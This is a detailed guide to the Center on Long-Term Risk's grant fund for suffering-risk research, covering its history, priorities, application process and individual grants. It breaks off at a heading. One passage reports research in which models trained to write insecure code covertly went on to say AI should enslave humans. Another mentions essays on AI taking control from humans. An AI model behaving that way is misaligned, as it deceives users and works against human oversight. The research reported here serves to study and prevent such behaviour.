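# The Center on Long-Term Risk Fund: grants for research on suffering risks

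## What the fund is, what it pays for and how to apply

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a small research charity in London, runs the CLR Fund, which makes grants to people and organisations whose work may reduce s-risks. These are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond any so far. The fund has paid for research projects, university degrees, time for career planning, and teaching buy-outs, which release an academic or doctoral student from teaching to do research. Applications are open all year.

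In late November 2026, the public list on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page showed 46 grants worth roughly $1.6 million. Only three date from 2025 or 2026, and they total about $8,000. The fund is open, but applicants who judge it by its older grants will expect too much.

### S-risks and conflict between AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk has described s-risks as suffering "on an unprecedented scale". The victims need not be human, and some of the fund's grants concern wild animals or digital minds (computer systems that might have experiences). An s-risk differs from a risk of human extinction because it involves a future with a great many minds, large numbers of them in misery.

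The fund is mostly interested in AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) gives the trustees' view that astronomical suffering would most likely involve transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as deeply as industrialisation did. The trustees name conflict between AI systems as the charity's main research subject.

The reasoning is roughly that if several powerful AI systems act for different companies or states and want different things, they will have to bargain, and one way to do that is to make threats. A threat is strongest when it targets something the other side cares about deeply, so a system acting for people who care about suffering might face a threat to cause a great deal of it. Usually neither side wants the threat carried out, and one backs down. The danger arises when both have committed in advance, one to carrying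 out the threat and the other to never giving in.

People find it hard to bind themselves in this way, but software might not. If two programs can read each other's source code, each can verify what the other will do. Researchers call the study of such cases open-source game theory. The same openness could help the programs cooperate. The fund, then called the EAF Fund, asked for research on both possibilities in its first call for applications (EAF Fund, 2019), along with work on surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is an extra aim that can be frustrated without great harm. A system adopts it deliberately, in the hope that threats will target it instead of what the system's owners really value.

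Some people who have worked on s-risks doubt that anyone can reduce them on purpose. Jesse Clifton, who wrote CLR's 2019 research agenda and later led the charity, stepped down in January 2025. He explained in the announcement (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025) that he had come to believe we are "clueless" about the sign of such work, meaning that we cannot tell whether a given intervention lowers or raises expected total suffering. The other researchers on CLR's conceptual team had moved to a similar view, but the board and the rest of the staff had not. Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, granted that long-term consequences are hard to predict, and that the low probability of the outcomes they want to prevent makes the problem worse, but they thought the work should continue. The objection applies to every grant the fund makes, because it would hold even if every funded project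 achieved its goals.

### History

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity, launched the fund in November 2018 as the EAF Fund. The fund held $68,638 at the time, and EAF expected to be able to allocate between $400,000 and $1.5 million in the first year. The first managers were Lukas Gloor, Brian Tomasik and Jonas Vollmer. One of them said the money would come from individual donors in the effective altruism movement (people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good), professional poker players and perhaps some other large donors.

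By the end of July 2019 the fund had about $800,000 available for its first open round, which closed on 12 August. Between September and December it made six grants, totalling a little over a quarter of that sum. A lack of money evidently did not limit its grantmaking. The managers cited the large amount of funding then available as one reason for approving one of the six, a grant for research on wild-animal welfare.

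In March 2020, EAF dropped its brand and renamed its research arm from the Foundational Research Institute to the Center on Long-Term Risk. It did so because it had handed off its work building the effective altruism movement in German-speaking countries and because people confused it with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate organisation (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). The new name deliberately leaves out "suffering" because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity and activism.

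CLR remained a project of EAF until the end of 2021, when its operations moved to an independent British charity. EAF kept paying some of the fund's grants on CLR's advice until 2024. EAF then went into liquidation, and it ceased operations in 2025, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* (2026) page. CLR now pays all grants itself.

### Priorities in 2018 and now

EAF sorted the fund's original priorities into two tiers. Tier 1 had four areas:

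- decision theory, because the way AI systems reason about each other's choices may affect whether they cooperate;
- AI alignment and "fail-safe" designs, with a preference for approaches whose failures would be comparatively mild;
- macrostrategy, the search for large considerations about the long-term future that others have missed;
- AI governance, meaning the norms and rules for developing AI.

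Tier 2 covered the theory and history of conflict, and moral circle expansion, the effort to have all sentient beings count morally. A reader commented on the launch announcement that these areas applied to much of AI risk in general, and one of the managers agreed. He wrote that the managers were most interested in researchers with questions specific to s-risks, but expected the work to do good in other ways too.

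CLR's own research has since narrowed. According to its *Research* page, most of its current work falls under two agendas, safe Pareto improvements and model personas.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were. In symbols, it is a rule *f* that turns each combination of strategies *s* into a new combination *f(s)*, with *u<sub>i</sub>(f(s)) ≥ u<sub>i</sub>(s)* for every *s* and every party *i*, where *u<sub>i</sub>* is party *i*'s payoff. Suppose, for example, that two AI systems dispute a resource. If one yields, they share it unequally. If neither yields, they fight and each loses 100. Suppose they agree beforehand to replace any fight with a harmless substitute that settles the dispute in the same way, but in which each loses only 1. Each system is then better off by 99 whenever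 they would have fought, and the peaceful outcomes stay the same.

The guarantee assumes that the original strategies stay fixed. Once the loss from a fight falls from 100 to 1, a system has less reason to yield and may begin to demand more. CLR's researchers list this as one of three obstacles to getting agents to adopt such changes. The others are that agreeing may signal how aggressive an agent is, and that the parties may disagree about which improvement to choose. In April 2026 CLR published a new agenda on the subject, with plans to test whether language models make commitments that would unwisely rule out such improvements, clarify the underlying concepts, and automate some of the research. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the charity described progress as "bottlenecked" by how few people it has working on the problem.

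The agenda on model personas is experimental. A persona is a bundle of correlated character traits in a language model, and CLR studies how malicious personas arise and how to prevent them. Much of the work builds on a finding by Jan Betley and colleagues, several of them connected with CLR. They trained models to write insecure computer code without telling the user, and the models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. Some models asserted that AI should enslave humans. In some cases, the share of misaligned answers reached 50%.

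One countermeasure is inoculation prompting. Researchers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it when the model goes into use. In a toy test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with an added instruction to speak Spanish learned to use capitals but still answered in English. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the trait, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. CLR later found side effects. For example, prompts similar to the one used in training can still bring out the trait. By mid-2026 CLR had decided to concentrate on malevolent personas.

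Several of the 2018 areas, most clearly AI governance and moral circle expansion, have no obvious place in either agenda. Decision theory and the theory of conflict remain mainly as part of the work on bargaining. CLR writes on the fund's page that it is most interested in people who want to do research in "our priority areas". But it describes its page of that name, first published in August 2020, as outdated, though it adds that several of the areas still matter to it. The fund therefore has no up-to-date list of topics of its own for applicants to consult.

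Applicants would do well to read the two current agendas first and treat the older page as background. Proposals outside both agendas are not ruled out. CLR invites applications from anyone it thinks can do high-quality work relevant to s-risks "now or in the future", whatever their background. Of the three most recent grants, one was for research on emergent misalignment, which clearly fits the personas agenda. The other two do not fit either agenda neatly. One was for research on acausal interactions between AI agents (agents taking account of each other's decisions without any causal contact), and the other was for research on the conditions for specific harmful scenarios. Applicants whose proposals do not fit neatly should explain the link to s-risks rather than rely on the managers to see it.

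### Applying

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists the fund as "Always open" on its *Work with us* page and says it reads applications as they arrive. CLR also lists its separate Research Affiliates Program there, which pays people to pursue their own research.

Individuals, charities and academic institutions can all receive grants. CLR and its affiliated projects cannot, because that would be a conflict of interest. Universities and colleges may charge overhead (the indirect costs of hosting a project) of up to 10% of direct costs, so a department whose project costs $50,000 in salaries and travel could add at most $5,000. Some universities normally charge much more, so academics should discuss the cap with their research office before drawing up a budget.

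Applicants fill in an online form linked from the fund's page. Judging by the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Privacy Policy* (2026), they will probably need to provide a CV, a work history, the names of referees and answers to CLR's questions. CLR may contact the referees and look at public sources such as published papers or a personal website. It sometimes uses AI tools to help read and summarise applications, but the person who decides reads the application itself. An optional diversity form plays no part in the assessment.

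CLR's public pages do not include the questions on the application form or the time a decision takes. They also omit the minimum, maximum and usual grant, the fund's current balance and the share of applications that succeed. The only indication of speed is from 2019, when the first payments went out 25 days after the deadline, but that was a fixed round under different managers. Applicants whose plans depend on a date, such as the start of a university term, may want to ask CLR about timing before they apply.

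Three fund managers, appointed by CLR's board, decide on grants by simple majority. The grants list shows Tobias Baumann, Emery Cooper and Stefan Torges beside every grant first paid since January 2023. Baumann co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, another organisation in this field, and has worked towards a doctorate on how machine-learning systems can learn to cooperate. Cooper is a former CLR researcher who moved to a cooperative AI lab at Carnegie Mellon University. Torges was CLR's director of operations until June 2023.

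Baumann and Cooper are probably still fund managers, and the third is either Torges or Tristan Cook, CLR's managing director. Granted AI, a website that collects funding opportunities, has reproduced a version of CLR's fund page with biographies of Baumann, Cooper and Cook, but not Torges. CLR probably wrote that version before October 2025, because it includes a note that the fund had made no grants yet that year. But CLR names Torges, and not Cook, beside the grants it paid in October 2025 and in February and March 2026. The trustees' report for 2024 also describes a committee with two board members, which fits Torges better, because the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists him and Baumann as trustees, but not Cook. An applicant with a personal or working tie to any of the four should mention it.

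### The 46 grants

Of the 46 grants, 25 went to research, 12 to study, 5 to career support and 4 to teaching buy-outs. CLR uses dollars to list all grants first paid before 2022, including several it made in pounds, euros or other currencies, and lists later grants in dollars, pounds or euros. The listed amounts add up to $1,391,501 plus £190,655 and €2,500. Study grants were larger on average, with the 12 totalling $606,413 plus £67,535, compared with $630,364 plus £115,120 and €2,500 for the 25 research grants. The five career support grants totalled about $30,000.

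| Year of first payment | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | $53,450 |
| 2019 | 6 | $223,247 |
| 2020 | 5 | $353,942 |
| 2021 | 7 | $530,819 |
| 2022 | 8 | $97,044 and £78,720 |
| 2023 | 5 | $62,788 and £29,000 |
| 2024 | 10 | $63,911, £81,735 and €2,500 |
| 2025 | 1 | $1,300 |
| 2026 (to late November) | 2 | $5,000 and £1,200 |

Each grant, including any later instalments or renewals, is counted in the year of its first payment. This somewhat inflates the totals for 2020 and 2021, when the fund began several grants that it later extended.

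The fund made the most grants in 2024, but it gave the most money in 2021, about three times the 2024 total. Nearly half of the 2021 money went to the University of Michigan in a single grant of $251,060. Grantmaking fell much more sharply after 2024, from ten grants that year to one in 2025 and two in the first eleven months of 2026. All three were for research, and none was above $5,000. The fund made its last study grant in December 2024, its last teaching buy-out in September 2023 and its last career grant in August 2022. CLR has not withdrawn any of these kinds of support, but the fund has not paid for a degree in almost two years.

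The list may also be incomplete. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) records seven grants for that year, including those that EAF paid on CLR's recommendation, but the list has only five. One of the report's examples, a travel grant for an independent researcher to spend time in London, matches none of the five. For 2024, the trustees' report has seven grants and the list has ten, although the total amounts are close. Differences in how CLR groups payments may explain some of this. The yearly counts are therefore approximate, but a discrepancy of two or three grants is too small to explain the fall after 2024.

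The fund's page gives no reason for that fall. CLR did change its leadership in January 2025, but the announcement does not mention the fund. In its annual review, CLR called 2025 "a year of significant transition" but still counted the fund among its activities (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025).

The accounts make it less likely that grants dwindled because the fund had run out of money. CLR keeps the fund separate from its own budget as a restricted fund, which means it may spend the money only on the purpose donors gave it for. The fund held £118,787 at the end of 2022, £128,044 at the end of 2023 and £127,507 at the end of 2024. Going by the list, that last balance is about twenty times what the fund has paid out since. In 2024 the fund took in £136,949 and granted £137,486, both far more than in 2023, when it took in £40,790 and paid out £31,533. Some of the 2024 income may have been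 a one-off, since EAF handed over restricted donations to CLR as it closed down, and the CLR Fund is CLR's only restricted fund.

The fund's current balance is harder to establish. In spring 2026, the latest accounts on the Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* register entry (charity number 1195079) were for 2024. CLR has filed each year's accounts at the end of the following October, so the balance for the end of 2025 should appear there around the end of October 2026.

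## Grants to academics and students

Most of the fund's money has gone to universities and to people who study or teach at them. For every grant first paid before 2022, the managers published their reasons, and often their doubts, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's grant list, so readers can compare what the managers hoped for with what the recipients later did.

### Bargaining agents at the University of Michigan

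In October 2021 the fund made its largest grant, $251,060, to the University of Michigan for two years of work under Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who leads the university's Strategic Reasoning Group. The money covered some of his time, one graduate student, part of a senior research scientist's time, travel and computing. The aim was to extend a method called empirical game-theoretic analysis and apply it to software agents that bargain.

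Game theorists usually start from a full description of what each player can do and knows, and what each outcome is worth. Some situations are too complicated to describe this way, but researchers can still simulate them. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) explains how to build a model of the game from those simulations. Researchers begin with a few strategies, run the simulator many times for each combination, and enter the average payoffs in a table. They solve the table for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. A learning algorithm then searches for a strategy that does better against that solution. If it finds one, the researchers add it to the table and repeat the process.

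The managers expected two benefits. Papers from the project might draw attention to bargaining from researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Other researchers might use the group's training environments and algorithms in their own work on bargaining. The managers disagreed about "the ultimate merit of this line of research" but did not publish the objections. They concluded that the grant was "a bet worth taking", apparently because of Wellman himself, an accomplished academic with ties to several AI safety organisations.

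In two papers, Wellman and two colleagues thank the Effective Altruism Foundation, which paid the grant. The lead author, Christine Konicki, was a doctoral student at Michigan and was probably the graduate student the grant supported.

*Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2023) uses a game tree to keep part of the order of events, which the usual payoff table leaves out. In the paper's example, a chance event has two outcomes, A and B. Over ten simulations of one pair of strategies, the first player's average payoff is 95.9, which is the figure the ordinary method would record. The tree method separates the six runs with outcome A, which average 97.5, from the four with outcome B, which average 93.5. It also uses ten runs of a second pair of strategies, in which A came up five times, to estimate the probability of A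 as 11/20. The new payoff estimate is 0.55 × 97.5 + 0.45 × 93.5 = 95.7.

The advantage comes from reusing data. If *c* combinations of strategies share the relevant part of the tree, the researchers' bound on the error shrinks by a factor of √*c*, so four combinations halve it. In tests on three abstract games, none about bargaining, the tree method estimated payoffs more accurately every time.

The second paper, *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025), introduced a bargaining game in which two players have up to five rounds to divide a pool of items. Each player has private values for the items and a private outside offer, which it receives if the talks fail. On its turn, a player can accept the other's proposal, walk away or make a new proposal. When it makes a proposal, it can also reveal whether its outside offer is high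 or low.

The researchers compared training the learning algorithm against an ordinary Nash equilibrium with training it against a subgame perfect equilibrium, which excludes threats that a player would have no reason to carry out when the time came. Training against the subgame perfect equilibrium reached a near-equilibrium faster at two intermediate settings for how quickly the tree grows (p-values from 0.006 to 0.021 in three tests). The results at other settings were less consistent.

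The group's paper provided much of what the managers had asked for, including a bargaining environment with public code. The game is still quite different from the conflicts that worry CLR, because its players cannot commit to actions in advance. A threat that would not be credible in this game could become credible if a program were able to commit to carrying it out.

Both expected benefits also depend on other people taking up the work, but the most direct follow-up is by the same three researchers. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) extends the approach to solutions that also specify what players believe about moves they cannot see. The only funder it credits is the US National Science Foundation, which had co-funded the two earlier papers. The US Army Research Office and Open Philanthropy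 funded *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a related comparison of 17 ways to train or program bargaining agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since given Chakraborty and Wellman $347,424 to measure cooperation among AI algorithms. With so many funders, it is hard to say how much of this research would have happened without the fund.

### Decision theory: Arif Ahmed and Daniel Kokotajlo

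Two of the fund's early teaching buy-outs paid for work on how an agent should choose when its choice is evidence about what another agent will do. Suppose two copies of a program each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one refuses, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each copy assigns a 90% chance to the other choosing as it does.

Causal decision theory tells an agent to consider only what its choice will bring about. The choice has no effect on the other copy, and refusing pays more whatever the other copy does, so the agent should refuse. Evidential decision theory tells the agent to weigh each outcome *o* by its probability given the act *a*:

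*V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)*, where *u(o)* is the value of the outcome.

Cooperating then scores 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, and refusing scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. If advanced AI systems reason in the second way, they might cooperate in cases where causal reasoners would not.

Ahmed, then a Reader in philosophy at the University of Cambridge, had already written a book on the subject. In October 2019 the fund paid £66,000 ($81,503) to release him from teaching for a year so that he could continue his research and write another. The managers thought the work could eventually help bring about more cooperative outcomes between competing AI systems. They also wanted academic philosophers to take non-causal theories more seriously, since much of the work in the area was done outside universities, and they wanted practice in making academic grants. However, they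 doubted that research this philosophical would ever apply to AI safety.

In 2021 Cambridge University Press published Ahmed's short book *Evidential Decision Theory*, probably the one the managers had in mind. The book meets the academic part of their aim, but it does not settle their doubt about whether the research would be useful to people who build or study AI systems.

One of the fund's first two grants went to Kokotajlo, a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. In November 2018 he received $27,450 to stop teaching for a year, which would double his research hours. He planned a dissertation on AI and decision theory, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation, and would work with Johannes Treutlein and Caspar Oesterheld, who both later received study grants from the fund. His main subject was acausal interaction between AI systems, including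 acausal trade, in which each party does something the other values because it expects the other to reason in the same way.

The managers wanted to know whether such interactions are possible and, if so, what they imply for effective altruists' priorities. Only a handful of people had done scholarly work on the topic. The managers did not publish any doubts about the grant.

In August 2019, during the funded year, Kokotajlo published an online essay on "commitment races". He argued that agents able to make binding commitments have a reason to make them before others do, and that this rush can end in disaster when the commitments clash. CLR sees a similar danger in threats between AI systems. Kokotajlo later became much better known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that he published with several co-authors in 2025.

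### Anthony DiGiovanni and the price of an hour

DiGiovanni was a second-year doctoral student in statistics at the University of Michigan when the fund began supporting him in August 2020. He received $83,342.53 in three instalments over about a year. Without the grant, he would have had to work as a teaching assistant for an introductory class. The fund's managers thought this would be much worse for his career, and his supervisor agreed. He planned to spend the time on multi-agent reinforcement learning and on broader questions about s-risks. CLR had already accepted him for its summer research fellowship, and the managers had been impressed by his earlier research.

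The first instalment of $36,080.69 paid for one semester's tuition and a stipend of $2,700 a month for four months. DiGiovanni estimated that it would free about 15 hours a week for 15 weeks, or 225 hours. By that estimate, the fund paid about $160 per hour freed.

The $160 is what the fund paid to move each hour of DiGiovanni's time from teaching to research, if his forecast was right. Only $10,800 of the grant, or $48 an hour, was his stipend. The remaining $25,280.69 was tuition, which a teaching post would presumably have covered. The $160 figure does not measure how many hours he actually worked or what the research was worth, and it leaves out any benefit to his career. The price of research time can vary a lot, since Kokotajlo's whole year cost the fund less than this one semester.

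DiGiovanni went on to work at CLR, which lists two papers he wrote with Jesse Clifton in 2022. One is about agents that can make commitments about when to reveal private information. The other, also written with Nicolas Macé, is about whether a concern for others' payoffs can survive evolution when complexity is penalized. DiGiovanni now leads CLR's work on safe Pareto improvements. CLR planned a four-week online course on the subject for August 2026, partly to find potential hires, with DiGiovanni holding office hours.

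The managers had predicted that he would probably make important contributions soon, and his later work is central to CLR's current priorities. CLR has been a main beneficiary. The fund is not allowed to make grants to CLR, but it paid for part of a future CLR researcher's training.

In September 2023 the fund paid $15,277 to release Nathaniel Sauerberg from teaching so that he could study safe Pareto improvements that rely on cryptographic commitments. In summer 2026 he was an external mentor to a CLR research fellow working on safe Pareto improvements.

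### Johannes Treutlein, Tobias Pulver and grants to former staff

The fund's largest grant to an individual was $144,579.10 for Treutlein's master's degree in computer science at the University of Toronto. The original award, in June 2020, was 129,784 Canadian dollars (US$95,596), with 54,474 Canadian dollars for tuition and 75,310 for living costs, including time-saving expenses such as renting a flat near the university. The pandemic delayed his start by several months, and the fund added $24,186 to cover them. In March 2022 the fund added another 30,010 Canadian dollars, because the first stipend covered only 17 months and Treutlein, like many students on the programme, had decided to take two years.

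The managers saw the grant as an investment in the recipient's career in technical AI safety. They cited his grades, his offers from several competitive programmes and his research on decision theory. They also admired his decision to give up a successful career in music for mathematics and machine learning, mainly to do good. But he did not intend to make s-risks his main subject, and they hoped only for occasional contributions.

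That expectation has proved fairly accurate. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) applies bargaining theory to agents who live in parts of the universe that can never affect each other, but whose choices are evidence about one another. He thanks the fund, CLR and several other funders. The fund deserves only part of the credit, since he wrote the first version in 2018, two years before the grant. He is now at Truthful AI, a research group, where he and Jan Betley led a 2026 study of how language models' own values affect their answers. A CLR researcher contributed to the study.

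Treutlein had also worked for CLR, and two of the three managers who approved the grant had worked with him. The fund decides by simple majority, so those two votes were enough to approve it.

Pulver's case was almost the same. In October 2019 the fund awarded him 63,000 Swiss francs ($63,456) for a two-year master's degree in Comparative and International Studies at ETH Zurich, and in 2021 it added $1,941.20 for survey work. He had left CLR because he thought AI governance suited him better. The managers praised his academic record, his interest in reducing s-risks and an independent research project he had done to test his fit for AI policy. Two of the three managers had also worked with him.

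In both cases, the managers said they had carefully considered the potential conflict of interest. Two of them knew the applicant and reported "high confidence" in the assessment, and the third was also in favour. The managers added that grants within their existing network are particularly cost-effective for them to make, and that they were spending time getting to know other potential recipients.

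People who have worked with an applicant know things that a form or reference would not include, and a small fund saves time by relying on that knowledge. But the managers' confidence came from the same relationship that created the conflict, so it is not evidence that the relationship didn't sway them. The third manager's agreement is better evidence, though that manager may have relied on what the other two said. The managers do not mention a recusal or an outside assessor for either grant. In 2019, the same three had consulted outside advisers about a $20,000 grant to a team of four.

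Kaj Sotala, another former CLR employee, received $50,083 in January 2020 for independent research. The managers thought a grant suited him better than a job because his work lay outside CLR's priorities. Together, the three former employees received $260,059, about 45% of the money for grants that began in 2019 and 2020.

### Study grants in 2023 and 2024

The grant list briefly describes each grant first paid since the start of 2022 but doesn't give the managers' reasons for it. It shows six study grants for 2023 and 2024.

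| First paid | Recipient | What the grant supported | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Eleos Citrini | MPhil in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms, University of Cambridge | $38,511 |
| January 2024 | Anonymous | Tuition fees for a university course | $35,911 |
| August 2024 | Sylvester Kollin | Tuition and living costs for an MSc in philosophy of science, London School of Economics | £39,180 |
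| October 2024 | Julia Karbing | DPhil in engineering science, on machine learning and multi-agent safety | £10,355 |
| December 2024 | Anonymous | Tuition and living costs for a university course | $25,000 |
| December 2024 | Ali Ladak | Final year of a PhD on the moral psychology of animals and digital minds | £18,000 |

These awards were much smaller than Treutlein's. The largest, Kollin's, was roughly $50,000, and he had received £3,000 from the fund in 2023 for independent research on decision theory. The subjects were broader than CLR's two current agendas. Karbing's doctorate is the only one whose description mentions safety between AI systems. Ladak's concerns how people think about the moral standing of animals and digital minds, and his grant is still the fund's most recent for study.

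## Grants to independent researchers and small organisations

Outside universities, the fund has mostly paid people to work on their own, usually for two months to a year. Recipients include a mathematician who left the technology industry, a team that asked for almost four times what it received, and several people who soon afterwards took jobs at CLR.

### Nisan Stiennon and the meaning of cooperation

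In May 2021 Stiennon received $81,000 for a year of theoretical research on what it means for two agents to cooperate. The grant is the fund's largest to an independent researcher.

Suppose two AI systems, both built to be fair, have to divide the gains from a deal. One treats an equal split as fair, while the other treats a split in proportion to what each side contributed as fair. To avoid exploitation, each refuses any offer it considers unfair, so they may end up in conflict even though both are trying to cooperate.

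The fund's managers wrote that CLR wants agents that can reliably cooperate with any other agent when both are trying to. Developers can't build or test for that property until someone defines "trying to cooperate". The difficulty remains even if the agents can read each other's source code. Researchers in open-source game theory have found programs that look certain to betray each other but cooperate, and others that do the reverse.

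Stiennon proposed to make the concept precise by proving theorems about such programs. The managers based their view of him on his CV, a reference and his conversation with a CLR staff member. They thought the chance of progress was high enough but were unsure whether his methods were ideal.

In November 2021, Stiennon posted a short essay on higher-order game theory, the only publication that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* credits to the grant. The essay sorts agents by how many steps ahead they reason. An order-0 agent picks an action without predicting anything. An order-1 agent predicts its opponent's action and plays the best reply. An order-2 agent takes into account that its opponent will reply to whatever it does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. An order-2 driver resolves to go straight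 because an order-1 opponent will foresee this and swerve. Stiennon wrote that beyond order 2, Chicken becomes a commitment race, the danger that Kokotajlo had described in 2019.

In symbols, *A<sub>n+1</sub> = [ΔA<sub>n</sub> → ΔA<sub>n</sub>]*, where *A<sub>n</sub>* is the set of agents of order *n* and *ΔA<sub>n</sub>* is the set of probability distributions over them. An agent of order *n* + 1 is a rule that takes beliefs about how the opponent will behave at order *n* and returns the agent's own behaviour at that order. When two such agents meet, each one's beliefs have to match what the other does. The procedure then repeats at each lower order until both have chosen an action.

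One of Stiennon's examples shows why cooperation is difficult to define. In the earlier game, two programs get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both refuse, while a program that refuses alone gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An order-3 agent might commit to being 51% as likely to cooperate as its opponent is. The opponent's best reply is then to cooperate for certain, which earns it 0.51 × 3 = 1.53 instead of the 1 it would get by always refusing. The order-3 agent gets 0.51 × 3 + 0.49 × 5 = 3.98. This outcome is efficient, since neither program could do better without the other doing worse. A definition that required only efficiency would therefore count it as cooperation, although it looks a lot like extortion.

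Stiennon called the essay a work in progress and left much of the mathematics for later. He promised another post describing an agent that would play the best reply to any order-1 opponent and reach an efficient outcome against a copy of itself. By late 2024 he had not published it on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as Nisan. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of an online course, describes the search for a formal definition as ongoing research.

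The grant may have done more for Nisan Stiennon's career. According to his Future of Life Institute profile, he has a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford and worked at Google and then OpenAI, where he trained language models to summarise texts, before turning to game theory in 2021 with the grant and a CLR summer fellowship. In 2022 he became the first postdoctoral fellow in a programme run by the institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The fellowship offered $80,000 a year for up to three years, and he held it at the University of California, Berkeley. The fund's managers had hoped the grant would enable further work in the same area. It probably helped, though a researcher with his record might have won the fellowship anyway.

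### Samuel Martin and funding in stages

Stiennon received a single payment, while Martin, who had a background in multi-agent reinforcement learning, received several grants over time. In July 2021 the fund gave Martin £12,000 for three months to work out which catastrophes existing research on multi-agent AI safety might prevent and what success would look like. It renewed the grant in November 2021 and May 2022, each time with £24,000 for six months. In January 2023 it paid him £26,000 more for a proposal to link current multi-agent research to s-risk scenarios.

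This arrangement limited the fund's possible losses, because if the first three months had gone badly, the managers could have stopped after spending a fifth of the £60,000 that the original project eventually cost. They also had three essays to read before the first renewal, which Martin published in September 2021, on how AI systems might take control from humans. The essays compared scenarios that other people had proposed, looking at factors such as how suddenly AI improves and whether one system takes over or many do. Four managers who had played no part in the first award approved the renewals. They did not publish separate reasons, so it is unclear how much the essays influenced them.

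A year later, Martin contributed to a series that was closer to the fund's interests, on when technical work could reduce conflict between advanced AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported in its review of 2022 that the series "didn't get much engagement", although outside researchers had given some positive feedback on drafts.

CLR gives the length of a few other research grants, so it is possible to compare what they paid per month.

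| Recipient | Subject | Length | Amount | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nisan Stiennon (2021) | What it means to cooperate | 12 months | $81,000 | $6,750 |
| Samuel Martin (2021–22) | Multi-agent AI safety and catastrophe scenarios | 15 months | £60,000 | £4,000 |
| Anton L. (2022) | Moral uncertainty and the priority of s-risks | 2 months | £9,060 | £4,530 |
| Nandi Schoots (2022) | Why neural networks tend to learn simple patterns | 3 months | £9,060 | £3,020 |
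| Lukas Holter Melgaard (2022) | Summary of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty | 3 months | £9,600 | £3,200 |
| Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea (2022) | The possibility that advanced AI arrives soon | 12 months | £43,000 | £3,583 |

These figures give applicants a rough guide to what the fund has considered reasonable, but not to what it is likely to pay now. Schoots later won the same fellowship as Stiennon, according to the Future of Life Institute, and held it at Oxford.

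### Timothy Chan: three grants in three years

In July 2021 the fund gave Chan £4,500 ($6,393) to move from Hong Kong to Beijing for four months and work on his own projects alongside people interested in global priorities. The managers had the impression that he was "seriously committed to reducing s-risks" and could contribute later. A year later, the fund paid $85,144 for his conversion master's in computer science, a degree for graduates of other subjects. In July 2024 it paid him £9,000 for a joint project on "model punitive evals", presumably tests of how readily language models punish.

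The travel grant cost less than a tenth as much as the degree, and it gave the managers a year to get to know him before the larger decision. Two of them, Emery Cooper and Stefan Torges, took part in all three awards. The sequence ends in research on AI models, which the managers presumably hoped for when they funded the degree. But this kind of support favours people the fund already knows, and a newcomer with the same plan for a master's would have had no earlier grant to point to.

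### The Modeling Cooperation team

In 2019 Miles Tidmarsh, Vasily Kuznetsov, Paolo Bova and Jonas Emanuel Müller asked for $75,000 and got $20,000 to study how cooperation might defuse a race to build powerful technology such as AI. They planned to extend an existing model, Racing to the Precipice, in which competing teams can gain speed by neglecting safety. They would do this with agent-based modelling, simulating many actors who each follow set rules and observing the overall result.

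The managers consulted advisers inside and outside the organisation. Many liked the general direction and thought the team competent. However, one person who examined the project in more detail reached a tentatively negative conclusion and said the team might need more research experience. Another doubted that agent-based models could yet produce useful findings about AI races, and urged the applicants to make sure their work would connect to real problems. The team often asked for outside opinions, but the managers thought it made less good use of criticism than other recipients did.

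The advisers wanted evidence that the team could carry out the research and that the results would apply outside the simulation, but they did not object to the topic. Applicants with a modelling project could answer both points in advance by including a finished piece of work and naming a real decision that the model might change. Finished or nearly finished work seems to count for a lot. In the same round, the managers gave Jaime Sevilla £10,000 although they did not consider his project a priority, and wrote that they might have turned him down if a draft paper on quantum computing and AI alignment had not impressed them.

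The managers treated the $20,000 as an investment in the four people and encouraged them to consider other lines of research. They were impressed by Müller's long commitment to effective altruism, his effort to understand the literature on s-risks and his awareness that such work can accidentally do harm. Some of them also thought their pessimism might be mistaken. The team could continue with its original plan, but with 27% of the budget it had asked for. Applicants may therefore want to explain what they could do with part of the money they request.

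### Wild Animal Initiative and other charities

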